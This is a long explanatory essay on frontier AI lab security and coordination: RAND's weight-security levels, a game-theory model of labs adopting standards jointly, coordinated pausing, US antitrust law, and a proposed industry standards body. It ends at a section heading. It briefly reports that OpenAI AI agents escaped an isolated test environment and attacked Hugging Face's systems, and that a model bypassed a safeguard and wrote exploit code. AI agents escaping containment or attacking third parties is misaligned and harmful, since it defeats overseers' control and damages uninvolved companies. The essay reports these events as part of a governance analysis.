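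RAND then built its scale in four steps:

1. It sorted attackers into five categories by their resources, from amateurs to the most capable states working on a top priority.
2. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees to a military takeover. Most had happened somewhere. The researchers also included a method if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several said that it had happened in secret.
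3. The experts scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each category of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They commented on draft scores over several rounds and argued about them in workshops. Most of them commented on only a minority of the methods.
4. The researchers assigned defences to five Security Levels. A defence against a particular method belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. If crime syndicates score 1 for a method and leading state hackers score 2, for example, the defence first appears at SL4.

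The researchers adjusted the result with the experts, partly to add backup defences in case one failed. Each level includes everything below it.

| Level | Attackers to stop | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access controls, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, logs of every sensitive interaction, outside security reviews |
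| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights even while a processor is using them, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, formal verification of key hardware, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

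By this table, a lab that keeps weights on laptops does not reach even SL2.

The experts interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed more sharply about the levels above that. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also said a lab had to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The evidence is therefore weakest for the security levels that later gave Anthropic the most trouble.

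RAND offered its levels as a rough guide to how much protection a set of measures is likely to provide, not as a standard. General security frameworks had been moving from fixed levels to letting each organisation choose its own requirements, which is reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money. RAND thought fixed levels made more sense when a theft could harm everyone, but it warned that a list of measures can distract a security team from its own most urgent problems. Karnofsky has the same worry about Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights.

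Labs and officials have both started using the RAND scale. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends specific RAND levels for models that reach specific thresholds. Anthropic kept its own AI Safety Levels, although Karnofsky treats RAND's report as the reference for what it would take to stop the strongest states. In July 2026, the US government's standards institute, NIST (2026), organised a workshop on data centre security that included talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and on a set of SL5 requirements. But showing that a lab has reached a level is much harder than naming one. RAND calls that assessment challenging and even controversial, because systems differ so much and experts disagree.

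### Is SL5 possible yet?

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It had deliberately left out measures that required novel research, but some of the necessary equipment still did not exist, some changes could take years, and labs would probably need help from the national security community.

Model weights were hardest to protect in commercial use. A lab can put stored weights on an isolated network, but a model that serves customers over the internet needs an outside connection. RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practices could defend such a system against a determined and capable state.

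In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, later proposed a national effort to reach SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data centre operators and chip providers, are writing a roadmap and a standard together. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of such a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which argues that security rules for AI data centres should reduce productivity as little as possible and be easy to update.

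RAND has also partly revised its own judgement. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), it says SL5 facilities for running trained models "can be built today with proven technologies". The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. RAND recommends these facilities for national security and emergency response.

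This design is for a specialised facility and covers only part of a model's life. In 2024 RAND listed five settings in which a lab must protect its weights, including training and research. If a lab trains a model on an ordinary network and then moves it to an SL5 facility, a thief can steal it before the move. The design also doesn't show that a company could serve a mass market at SL5. Karnofsky had argued that Anthropic could secure its models against states within two years only by pausing or by offering them in very limited settings, and the new design fits the second option fairly well. The flat claim that SL5 is impossible is out of date, but his narrower one about a fast-moving commercial lab may still be right.

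### What changed Karnofsky's mind?

Karnofsky has worked on the same policies from outside and inside a lab, so his case is a useful test of how much inside information matters. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and by February he was pushing to remove the commitments that people read as promises to pause.

RAND's 2024 report thanks him for help with editing, reviewing or strategic thinking. He says that when he first promoted RSPs, he already thought the most demanding requirement, protecting weights from states, would be impossible to meet if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the goal anyway, hoping that companies would agree it was desirable, start working towards it and eventually find a way to do it.

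He also assumed that companies knew better than he did what they could achieve and would object to anything they couldn't. The process failed at this step. He said in the 80,000 Hours interview that people had not necessarily thought the commitments through, and that companies had made some they would not keep. The information about what companies could achieve existed inside the labs and partly outside them, but it did not stop anyone from adopting the commitment.

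His view of weight security changed too, and an outsider could have made both of the arguments he gave in July 2025. One argument is that a lone terrorist who wanted to use stolen weights to make a biological weapon would have to break into a lab, retrain the model and run it on suitable hardware. Anyone with the resources for all that probably has an easier way to do harm, so theft is a small part of this threat, though it may be a large part of others.

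The other argument is that confidentiality (keeping information from thieves) helps mainly when every company has it, while integrity (keeping attackers from sabotaging a system or hiding a secret loyalty in it) helps even when only some do. Suppose ten companies have equally capable models and three of them protect their weights perfectly. A state can still steal from one of the other seven, so the world gains little. But if attackers sabotage seven of the companies, the three that remain reliable are very valuable. The argument is weaker if one company is far ahead, because a thief then has no equivalent model to steal elsewhere.

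Other lessons do seem to have come from working inside a lab. Karnofsky says he now has a better sense of how hard it is to stop the strongest attackers. He also came to prefer vaguer commitments, because staff keep asking whether they are meeting a loosely worded goal, while a list of specific controls goes out of date. An outsider might have guessed this but would have had trouble observing it.

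Events also mattered. The prospects for regulation were worse than he had hoped, and the public treated revisions as betrayals when he had expected them to be routine. People outside Anthropic could have noticed both. He also cites the ambiguous results of a biology trial and the experience of putting ASL-3 into practice. These may have strengthened his view, but they can't have started it, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 three months after he began pushing for the rewrite, and the trial's results were still unpublished more than nine months after that.

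It is harder to tell how much his interests shape his views. His wife co-founded Anthropic, and his interviewer said the family's stake was worth tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. He had this conflict of interest before he took his job, and he promoted the original commitments despite it, so it cannot fully explain why he turned against them, although the stake has presumably grown with the company. In 2025 he also became responsible for a policy whose burdens he and his colleagues felt every day. He thinks Anthropic would be wrong to give up its place at the frontier for a pause that would reduce risk very little. That may be correct, but it is also a comfortable conclusion for someone who works there. He says of people who speak from inside a company, "You shouldn't trust them," and tells listeners to consider their incentives.

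Inside information explains his views on how to word a goal much better than it explains his opposition to a unilateral pause. He opposes such a pause mainly because of how he expects competitors and governments would react, and being an employee gives him only a limited advantage in predicting that.

### Why not leave it to the insiders?

A lab has a reason to call an expensive rule infeasible. "Infeasible" can mean that nobody knows how to do something, that nobody can do it by the deadline, or that it would cost more than the company wants to pay. An outside author should find out which the lab means. RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 defences that would seriously hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Readers can't tell from RAND's summary of these disputes which experts worked for a lab, or whether those were the experts who thought the harm too great.

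One of the disputes shows why scepticism is reasonable. Some experts told RAND that limiting how fast data could leave systems with access to the weights was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Others called it extremely useful and said it need not interfere with that use. By May 2025 Anthropic had made limits on outgoing data a central part of its ASL-3 security, and it kept selling its models. Anthropic's limits may differ in detail from those the experts discussed, and Karnofsky regards the benefit as debatable, but the warning about severe harm looks too pessimistic.

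Some outsiders also know things about state attacks that labs do not. RAND found eight methods of attack that are probably out of reach for ordinary criminals but feasible for capable states, and it suggested that many companies might not be watching for them. Many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company's security team can therefore underestimate these attackers even if it knows its own network perfectly.

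Outsiders can also compare labs. Karnofsky admits that Anthropic finds it very hard to learn what safeguards its competitors have. A researcher who interviews security staff at several labs, however, can notice that one already does what another calls impossible. Outsiders can also bring in methods from other industries. A later RAND report on getting AI companies to follow security standards draws on the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors.

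In 2023 lab staff did not seem especially reluctant to accept standards. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society about 50 practices that labs might adopt, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with all 50, and 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. Lab staff agreed more strongly, on average, than respondents from universities and civil society.

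This counts against the idea that insiders reject whatever outsiders propose. But the survey asked what labs should do without specifying a cost or a deadline, and the people who answered may have been unusually keen on safety. Supporting an outside audit is easy before anyone has said what the auditors may see or whether they can delay a release. Three years later, most disagreements are about such details.

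### Getting the information out

The easiest remedy is to meet the affected companies early. When Karnofsky was collecting case studies in 2023, Lewis Bollard, an expert on farm animal welfare, suggested holding "listening meetings" with companies before a draft was too far along. The companies would feel included, and the drafters would hear objections while they could still change the text. Such meetings should catch simple errors, such as a rule written for one model when the lab keeps many versions. They work less well when companies exaggerate their costs, or when they accept a requirement without working out what it will take to meet it, as happened with the early RSPs.

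People can be more candid in confidential interviews. Some of RAND's experts chose not to be named, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), used input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. Interviews are a good way to learn what experienced people think a defence requires, but they are less useful for establishing what a particular lab has done, because the interviewee may not be allowed to say and the researcher can't check.

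Writing the standard with the labs, as the SL5 task force does, brings in tacit knowledge that an interviewer would not know to ask about. An engineer who reads a draft can spot that a clause will break something, even if she could not have listed all such problems in advance. The drawback is that people who will have to pay for the rule help decide how strict it is. Including chip makers and national security officials gives some protection against this, since they can challenge a lab's claim about what is possible.

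Moving staff between labs and standards bodies has similar benefits, but the conflicts of interest can last longer. Someone who leaves a lab may keep shares in it and remain bound by confidentiality, and their knowledge of its systems soon goes out of date. Short secondments, with financial interests disclosed, would limit both the conflicts of interest and the loss of current knowledge. People who move the other way, as Karnofsky did, improve the lab's understanding of standards more than the public's understanding of the lab, unless they write about it as openly as he has.

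The most ambitious remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a lab's systems and staff. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators could see the internal use, unpublished results and release plans that outside authors usually guess at.

The best-documented access so far is METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR published its findings, with Anthropic's redactions, before 10 November, so the work must have begun by late August, before Anthropic promised lasting access. The 11 weeks show what Anthropic was already willing to allow, but they fall short of that promise. OpenAI's promise will be hard to judge until it is clear how long the evaluators stay, what they can open without asking, and who decides what they publish.

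Karnofsky explained in February 2026 why Anthropic was cautious about outside review. A reviewer has great credibility and sees highly sensitive information. A company that receives an unfair verdict has little recourse, because it can't argue about that information in public. Independence is also hard to arrange, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community, and employees' donations could become a major source of income for the nonprofits best able to do the reviews.

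Even a well-placed evaluator can help standards writers only by sharing some of what they learn. Standards writers rarely need the secrets themselves. They may be able to write a workable rule about testing knowing only that labs typically use a model internally for several months before release, or that a certain check adds 2% to 5% to the cost of an answer. Evaluators at two or more labs could publish ranges like these without revealing which figure belongs to which company.

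## When will competing labs adopt a standard together?

A lab may hesitate to adopt a standard if its competitors might not, even when it knows exactly how much the standard will burden it. This kind of fear was one reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Labs can agree on some rules once each trusts the others to comply, but every lab would be tempted to break other rules even with that trust.

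### Two labs and one standard

A small model shows the difference. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real labs. Two labs each decide whether to adopt a safety standard, and four quantities affect the decision:

- *r* is how much one lab's adoption lowers each lab's expected loss from an AI disaster. Both labs benefit, whichever one adopts.
- *c* is what adoption costs the lab that adopts.
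- *l* is the extra loss to a lab that adopts alone, for example because customers move to its rival.
- *g* is what a lab gains by holding out while its rival adopts.

The table shows what a lab gets in each case when r = 5, l = 4 and g = 1.

| What happens | Payoff to the lab | Cheap standard (c = 2) | Expensive standard (c = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs adopt | 2r − c | 8 | 4 |
| The lab adopts alone | r − c − l | −1 | −5 |
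| The lab holds out while its rival adopts | r + g | 6 | 6 |
| Neither adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the cheap standard, a lab should adopt if it expects its rival to adopt, since 8 is more than 6, and hold out if it expects its rival to hold out, since 0 is more than −1. Assurance that the rival will adopt is therefore enough, and it doesn't have to be complete. If the rival will adopt with probability *q*, adopting is worth 8*q* − (1 − *q*) on average and holding out is worth 6*q*, so adopting is better whenever *q* is above one third.

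Under the expensive standard, each lab does better by holding out, whether its rival adopts (6 rather than 4) or holds out (0 rather than −5). Both therefore hold out and get 0, although each would get 4 if they adopted together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance doesn't solve it, because a lab that is sure its rival will adopt still gains by holding out. A penalty larger than 2 for holding out makes joint adoption stable, though two labs that distrust each other could still both hold out. A penalty larger than 5 makes adopting the better choice whatever the other lab does.

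Some of Anthropic's safeguards, such as its weapons classifiers, were cheaper than either example, since the company built them without waiting for its rivals. Protecting model weights from the strongest states, or pausing for years, looks much more like the expensive standard.

The model leaves out several things that make agreement harder, including additional labs, some of them in other countries. Suppose a third lab never adopts, and competition from it lowers each adopter's payoff by the full 4. Joint adoption of the cheap standard is then worth only 4 to each adopter, less than the 6 from holding out, so the agreement fails. It holds only if the third lab lowers each adopter's payoff by less than 2.

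A lab can also claim to comply when it doesn't. Under the cheap standard it has little reason to cheat as long as its rival complies, but under the expensive one it does. A penalty of 10 with a 10% chance of detection amounts to an average penalty of only 1, which is too little to keep the labs in the agreement. The model also assumes that both labs assign the same value to r, but real labs disagree about how dangerous AI is.

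### Promises that depend on a rival

An escape clause like the one in Anthropic's earlier policies mainly protects the first lab to adopt a standard. Under the less demanding standard, a lone adopter that can withdraw quickly gets a payoff of about 0 instead of −1, so it risks little by going first. The clause does not help with the more demanding standard, because each lab would still prefer not to adopt it even if the other did. The clause also works only if the lab can find out what its rivals are doing.

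A promise to match a rival can do more to encourage adoption. In an essay on AI systems that build their own successors, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers this a remarkable statement from a market leader. If a lab is certain that its rival will copy whatever it does, it gets 4 by adopting and 0 by not adopting, even under the expensive standard, so it should adopt.

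Once the first lab has adopted the standard, however, its rival can get a payoff of 6 by breaking its promise and only 4 by keeping it. Two labs that both promise to go second can also wait for each other forever. Anthropic said only what it expected to do, which is weaker than a commitment. Its policy's promise to try to copy competitors' safeguards is more believable, because it covers only those that take few resources to match.

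OpenAI made a more dramatic promise in its Charter, its statement of principles. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A competitor would be unwise to rely on this promise because the Charter doesn't define which projects qualify or how close they must be, as Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

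When a lab adopts a standard publicly, rivals get some evidence of what it is doing, and employees and customers can reward it. Amodei says he asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He claims, in a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have said this. thezvi likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

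In the model, losing recruits is a penalty for not adopting the standard. Under the less demanding standard, a penalty above 1 makes adoption best in every case, so pressure from recruits could plausibly be decisive. This pressure is unlikely to offset what a lab would lose through a long pause, and it might even discourage one. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would find it easier to hire people who want to work at the frontier.

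Amodei expects companies to set standards together more successfully if permanent embedded evaluators can check compliance, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A rival mostly needs to know whether a lab is complying, and an evaluator could confirm that without revealing the lab's secrets. OpenAI quickly promised to admit evaluators after Anthropic had done so, as one would expect if both companies thought the burden was small. That promise is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a standard that took a model off the market.

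### The coordinated pausing scheme

The most detailed early plan for a joint response to a dangerous model dates from September 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails the tests, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
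3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
5. Work resumes only when the model and its safeguards reach a safety threshold.

The third step distinguishes the scheme from an ordinary company policy. A rival's similar model may soon develop the same capability, so stopping only the model that failed could achieve little.

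Alaga and Schuett described four versions. The table's last column gives Felstead's 2025 assessment of the risk that each would break US antitrust law.

| Version | What holds the labs to it | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each lab | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the labs, with penalties | The labs together | Considerable |
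| Mutual auditor | Each lab's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still present |
| Legal requirement | A regulator that can impose fines | The regulator | None for labs that are obeying the law |

These versions change the model's payoffs in different ways. Public pressure may be enough when a pause is short and cheap. A contract adds a penalty, though a lab with a very profitable AI model could pay it and carry on. Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor best balanced social benefit with the chance of adoption, but they wanted governments to require pauses eventually.

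They left some of the hardest questions open, including how dangerous a model must be to fail and how alike two models must be to count as similar. Labs would fight over these definitions because they determine who has to stop. A leading lab might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and a trailing lab might do so to catch up. If researchers kept improving their methods during a pause, capabilities could also jump suddenly when it ended.

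In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 93% of respondents agreed that labs should pause development after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the statement they agreed with didn't cover whether a lab should pause because of a test at another company.

### The separate pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work in 2026, but not under a joint scheme. OpenAI's pause followed a cybersecurity test in July, during which about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped their isolated environment and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success), slowed other development and paused work on its next model, Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum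 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had forced the company to stop.

Only part of this resembles the 2023 scheme. OpenAI stopped its own work, as in step 2, but it did so after a test had led to an attack on a real company, whereas the scheme was supposed to catch the danger during testing. Alaga and Schuett had warned that tests designed to draw out dangerous behaviour could be dangerous if an irresponsible organisation ran them. The biggest difference is at step 3, because no agreement required other labs to stop work on similar models, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

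The 2026 pauses show that a lab will sometimes stop without any assurance from its rivals. But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to pause, since another escape would have damaged it before anyone else. A short pause to repair a known fault also sets a lab back much less than an open-ended one. The pauses are therefore good evidence that labs will accept short interruptions after an accident, but weak evidence that they would stop because a competitor's model had failed a test.

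### What US law lets competitors agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They usually treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, as illegal per se, which means the companies can't defend the agreement by showing that it did some good.

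Felstead thinks most joint work on safety would probably survive an antitrust challenge. Labs can test each other's models, share reports of accidents and build models for safety research. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Sharing release dates or pricing plans is riskier. If labs agreed on a minimum price so that they could all afford safety research, a court would probably treat the agreement as ordinary price fixing.

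A joint pause is the hardest case because it is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and selling products. A court might treat the pause as a limit on output and condemn it without considering the labs' reasons. Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. As Felstead explains, an association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. The danger from AI may be different because most of the people at risk are not customers, but labs cannot be sure a court would accept this distinction.

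A lab that pauses on its own faces fairly little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. To work, a joint pause would need features such as firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, verification and penalties for leaving, but these are also evidence of an agreement. Without them, the legal risk is lower, but each lab loses the assurance it needs.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives standard-setting some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge a standards organisation's standard-setting by the rule of reason, and an organisation that notifies the authorities can limit its potential liability to actual damages, instead of the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim. O'Keefe and colleagues thought this protection made standard-setting a less risky way for labs to work together on safety. It is relevant to the standards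 body that the industry is planning.

But the clause on standard-setting mentions only the organisation, not the companies that take part in it. The act also protects contracts for joint research, but it excludes agreements that restrict what the participants may sell. A standards organisation could probably write a common test for dangerous capabilities with some protection. If the labs also agreed not to sell any model that failed the test, their legal position would be much weaker.

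Felstead's 2025 paper suggests several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- Congress could extend the act to cover pauses with narrow safety triggers, a time limit and a transparent process that others can review.
- Congress could exempt the exchange of information about severe AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. This would protect warnings more clearly than it would protect pauses.
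- The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, could issue new guidance on collaboration between competitors, with a safe harbour for AI safety research. They withdrew their old guidance in December 2024.
- A lab could describe a planned collaboration to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would sue. The department may decline to answer, and it can change its mind later.

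Only Congress can offer lasting protection, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if federal officials approve of an arrangement, and a new administration can have different priorities. Guidance from the two agencies would be quicker than legislation, but they asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 and had issued none by July, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

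### The argument over a waiver

Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that in September 2026 Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. About a week later, both remarks appeared in a lawsuit by four consumers, who accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) of agreeing to slow AI, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Several executives praising the same idea may fall well short of an agreement, but the case shows that labs risk private lawsuits even before they sign anything.

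Antitrust officials were sceptical about an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that large companies might use both to keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine safety collaboration needed no exemption because the law didn't prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these remarks and notes that they apply much better to sharing information about threats than to agreeing on the pace of development.

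That distinction accounts for much of the dispute. The officials are probably right that labs can already share warnings and test models together. Miller, a practising lawyer, also thinks the labs have more room for joint safety work than participants in the debate suggest. Amodei, however, wanted to discuss the speed of development, and Felstead's analysis gives a lab's lawyers good reason to be nervous about that discussion.

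The scope of the exemption is also disputed. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as narrow, but reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies feared it would strengthen the largest labs. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

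The critics have a point, because safety cooperation can exclude competitors. For example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a consortium that uses a powerful model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, and according to AI Central, consortium members get exclusive access to the model. Restricting access may be a sensible precaution, but it also gives members a commercial advantage. A narrow antitrust exemption with a stated trigger, an end date and outside verification would be harder to abuse than a general permission to coordinate. Whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection was still an open question on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put it to its contributors.

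### Would the labs slow down if they could?

A waiver would help only if the labs wanted to slow down together. In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky doubted that most of them did. He thought too many of them either didn't believe in the risks or were willing to take them. If Anthropic withdrew, he expected them to be pleased that they had a better chance of winning the AI race. Even if everyone who shared his worries stopped working on AI capabilities, he expected progress to slow only slightly.

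This is a claim about r, which strongly affects whether labs adopt a standard in the model. Suppose one lab still thinks r is 5, but its rival thinks it is only 1. Under the cheap standard, the rival expects a payoff of 0 if both adopt and 2 if it holds out while the other adopts. It will hold out whatever the other lab does, and it sees no gain even in a binding agreement between the two. The more worried lab can't get the assurance it needs, because its rival intends to hold out.

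A penalty of slightly more than 2 would change the result. The worried lab would then adopt even alone, since −1 is better than the penalty. Its rival would follow, because joining would bring 0 and holding out would bring less than 0. Rules that everyone must obey can therefore work on companies that don't believe in the danger. Karnofsky similarly said in the interview that he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy.

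Karnofsky has a stake in Anthropic's success, but this was a reasonable reading of the industry in 2025, when few leaders of competing labs were publicly asking to slow down.

By the following summer, many more people inside the labs were treating the race as a coordination problem. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios quotes another signatory, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

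In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI companies must slow down now so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, then coordination among labs in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought some of the coordination among labs would need government support for legal reasons.

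These statements weaken Karnofsky's claim, at least for the leading American companies, but they don't refute it, because people can support coordination without accepting the same limits. The July statement called for the ability to slow down and left open whether anyone should use it. Altman agreed with Amodei on pacing but made a firm promise only about evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A lab that delayed only a model's release could still use the model internally to build the next one, which is one of Amodei's main worries.

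Governments may now be a bigger obstacle than the labs. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. Amodei doesn't want a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States, and he supports tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Such limits give China another reason to suspect the plan, but in the model they also reduce how much an outsider can hurt the labs that adopt the standard, which makes an agreement among American labs easier to sustain.

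Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that fears of China catching up were overblown, partly because they expected any pause to be short. Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining that much time would probably require a longer or deeper slowdown than the pauses of 2026, and would give foreign rivals more time to catch up.

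## Can the labs run a standards body of their own?

Labs that want to follow a common standard need someone to write it, check that each lab complies and deal with any that don't. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a private organisation to do some of this work. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members. Public accounts of the plan describe its rules and tests in some detail, but not how it would enforce the rules.

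### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The labs already share one organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to TechCentral, Elon Musk's AI company was the only major frontier lab outside it in July 2026.

The Forum publishes briefs and technical reports on subjects such as what a company's safety framework should contain and how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. It also helped create a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. The Forum helps its members exchange information too, and in March 2025 it announced that they had agreed to share information about weaknesses in models and safeguards, threats from people trying to exploit them, and worrying new capabilities. For instance, a lab that discovers a jailbreak affecting several companies' models can warn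 the others before criminals find it.

This kind of cooperation can work without penalties. A lab gives up little by sending a warning, and every lab gains from receiving them, so sharing warnings resembles the undemanding standard in the two-lab model. The Forum would have trouble with anything more demanding, because it can't fine a member or hold back its models. Outsiders don't see most of what members tell each other, so they can't judge whether labs report embarrassing problems. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the Forum had no binding rule against doing so.

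### Hassabis's proposal of July 2026

The US government can restrict AI models without any agreed standard. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the commerce secretary placed both under export controls. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and in one case it wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker rival models could do the same, but it had to disable both models worldwide. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had followed no rules or protocol.

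Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more orderly process the following month. His design, as TechCentral describes it, had these parts:

- Funding: the labs would pay for the body, and Washington would back it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his reason, which was that the body would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.
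- Board: independent technical experts would hold a majority, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.
- Tests: the body would look for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology, and deception or independent action.
- Timing: labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.
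- Scope: the rules would cover every frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the body could also slow the industry if necessary. Hassabis thought labs would volunteer partly for prestige, since being tested would mark a lab as important. The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI supported him, and Musk called the framework a good starting point for discussion. Amodei had argued in June for something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

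A common test before release would let the same people examine every lab's models by the same methods, and each lab would know in advance what it had to pass. But laboratory trials take longer than the 30 days available, so the body would have to rely heavily on quick tests, which now resolve few questions about Anthropic's models in biology.

A review before release also comes too late for dangers that arise while a lab is testing a model or using it internally, as the Hugging Face attack did. Amodei's later proposals address this more directly. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that in November 2026 he asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

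TechCentral points out two other limits of the proposal. The government would keep its export-control powers, so officials could still shut down a model that had passed. The proposal also doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. A US deployment rule could keep a Chinese company's paid service off the American market, but it could do little about a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall weights after they are released.

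### From a federal plan to a private one

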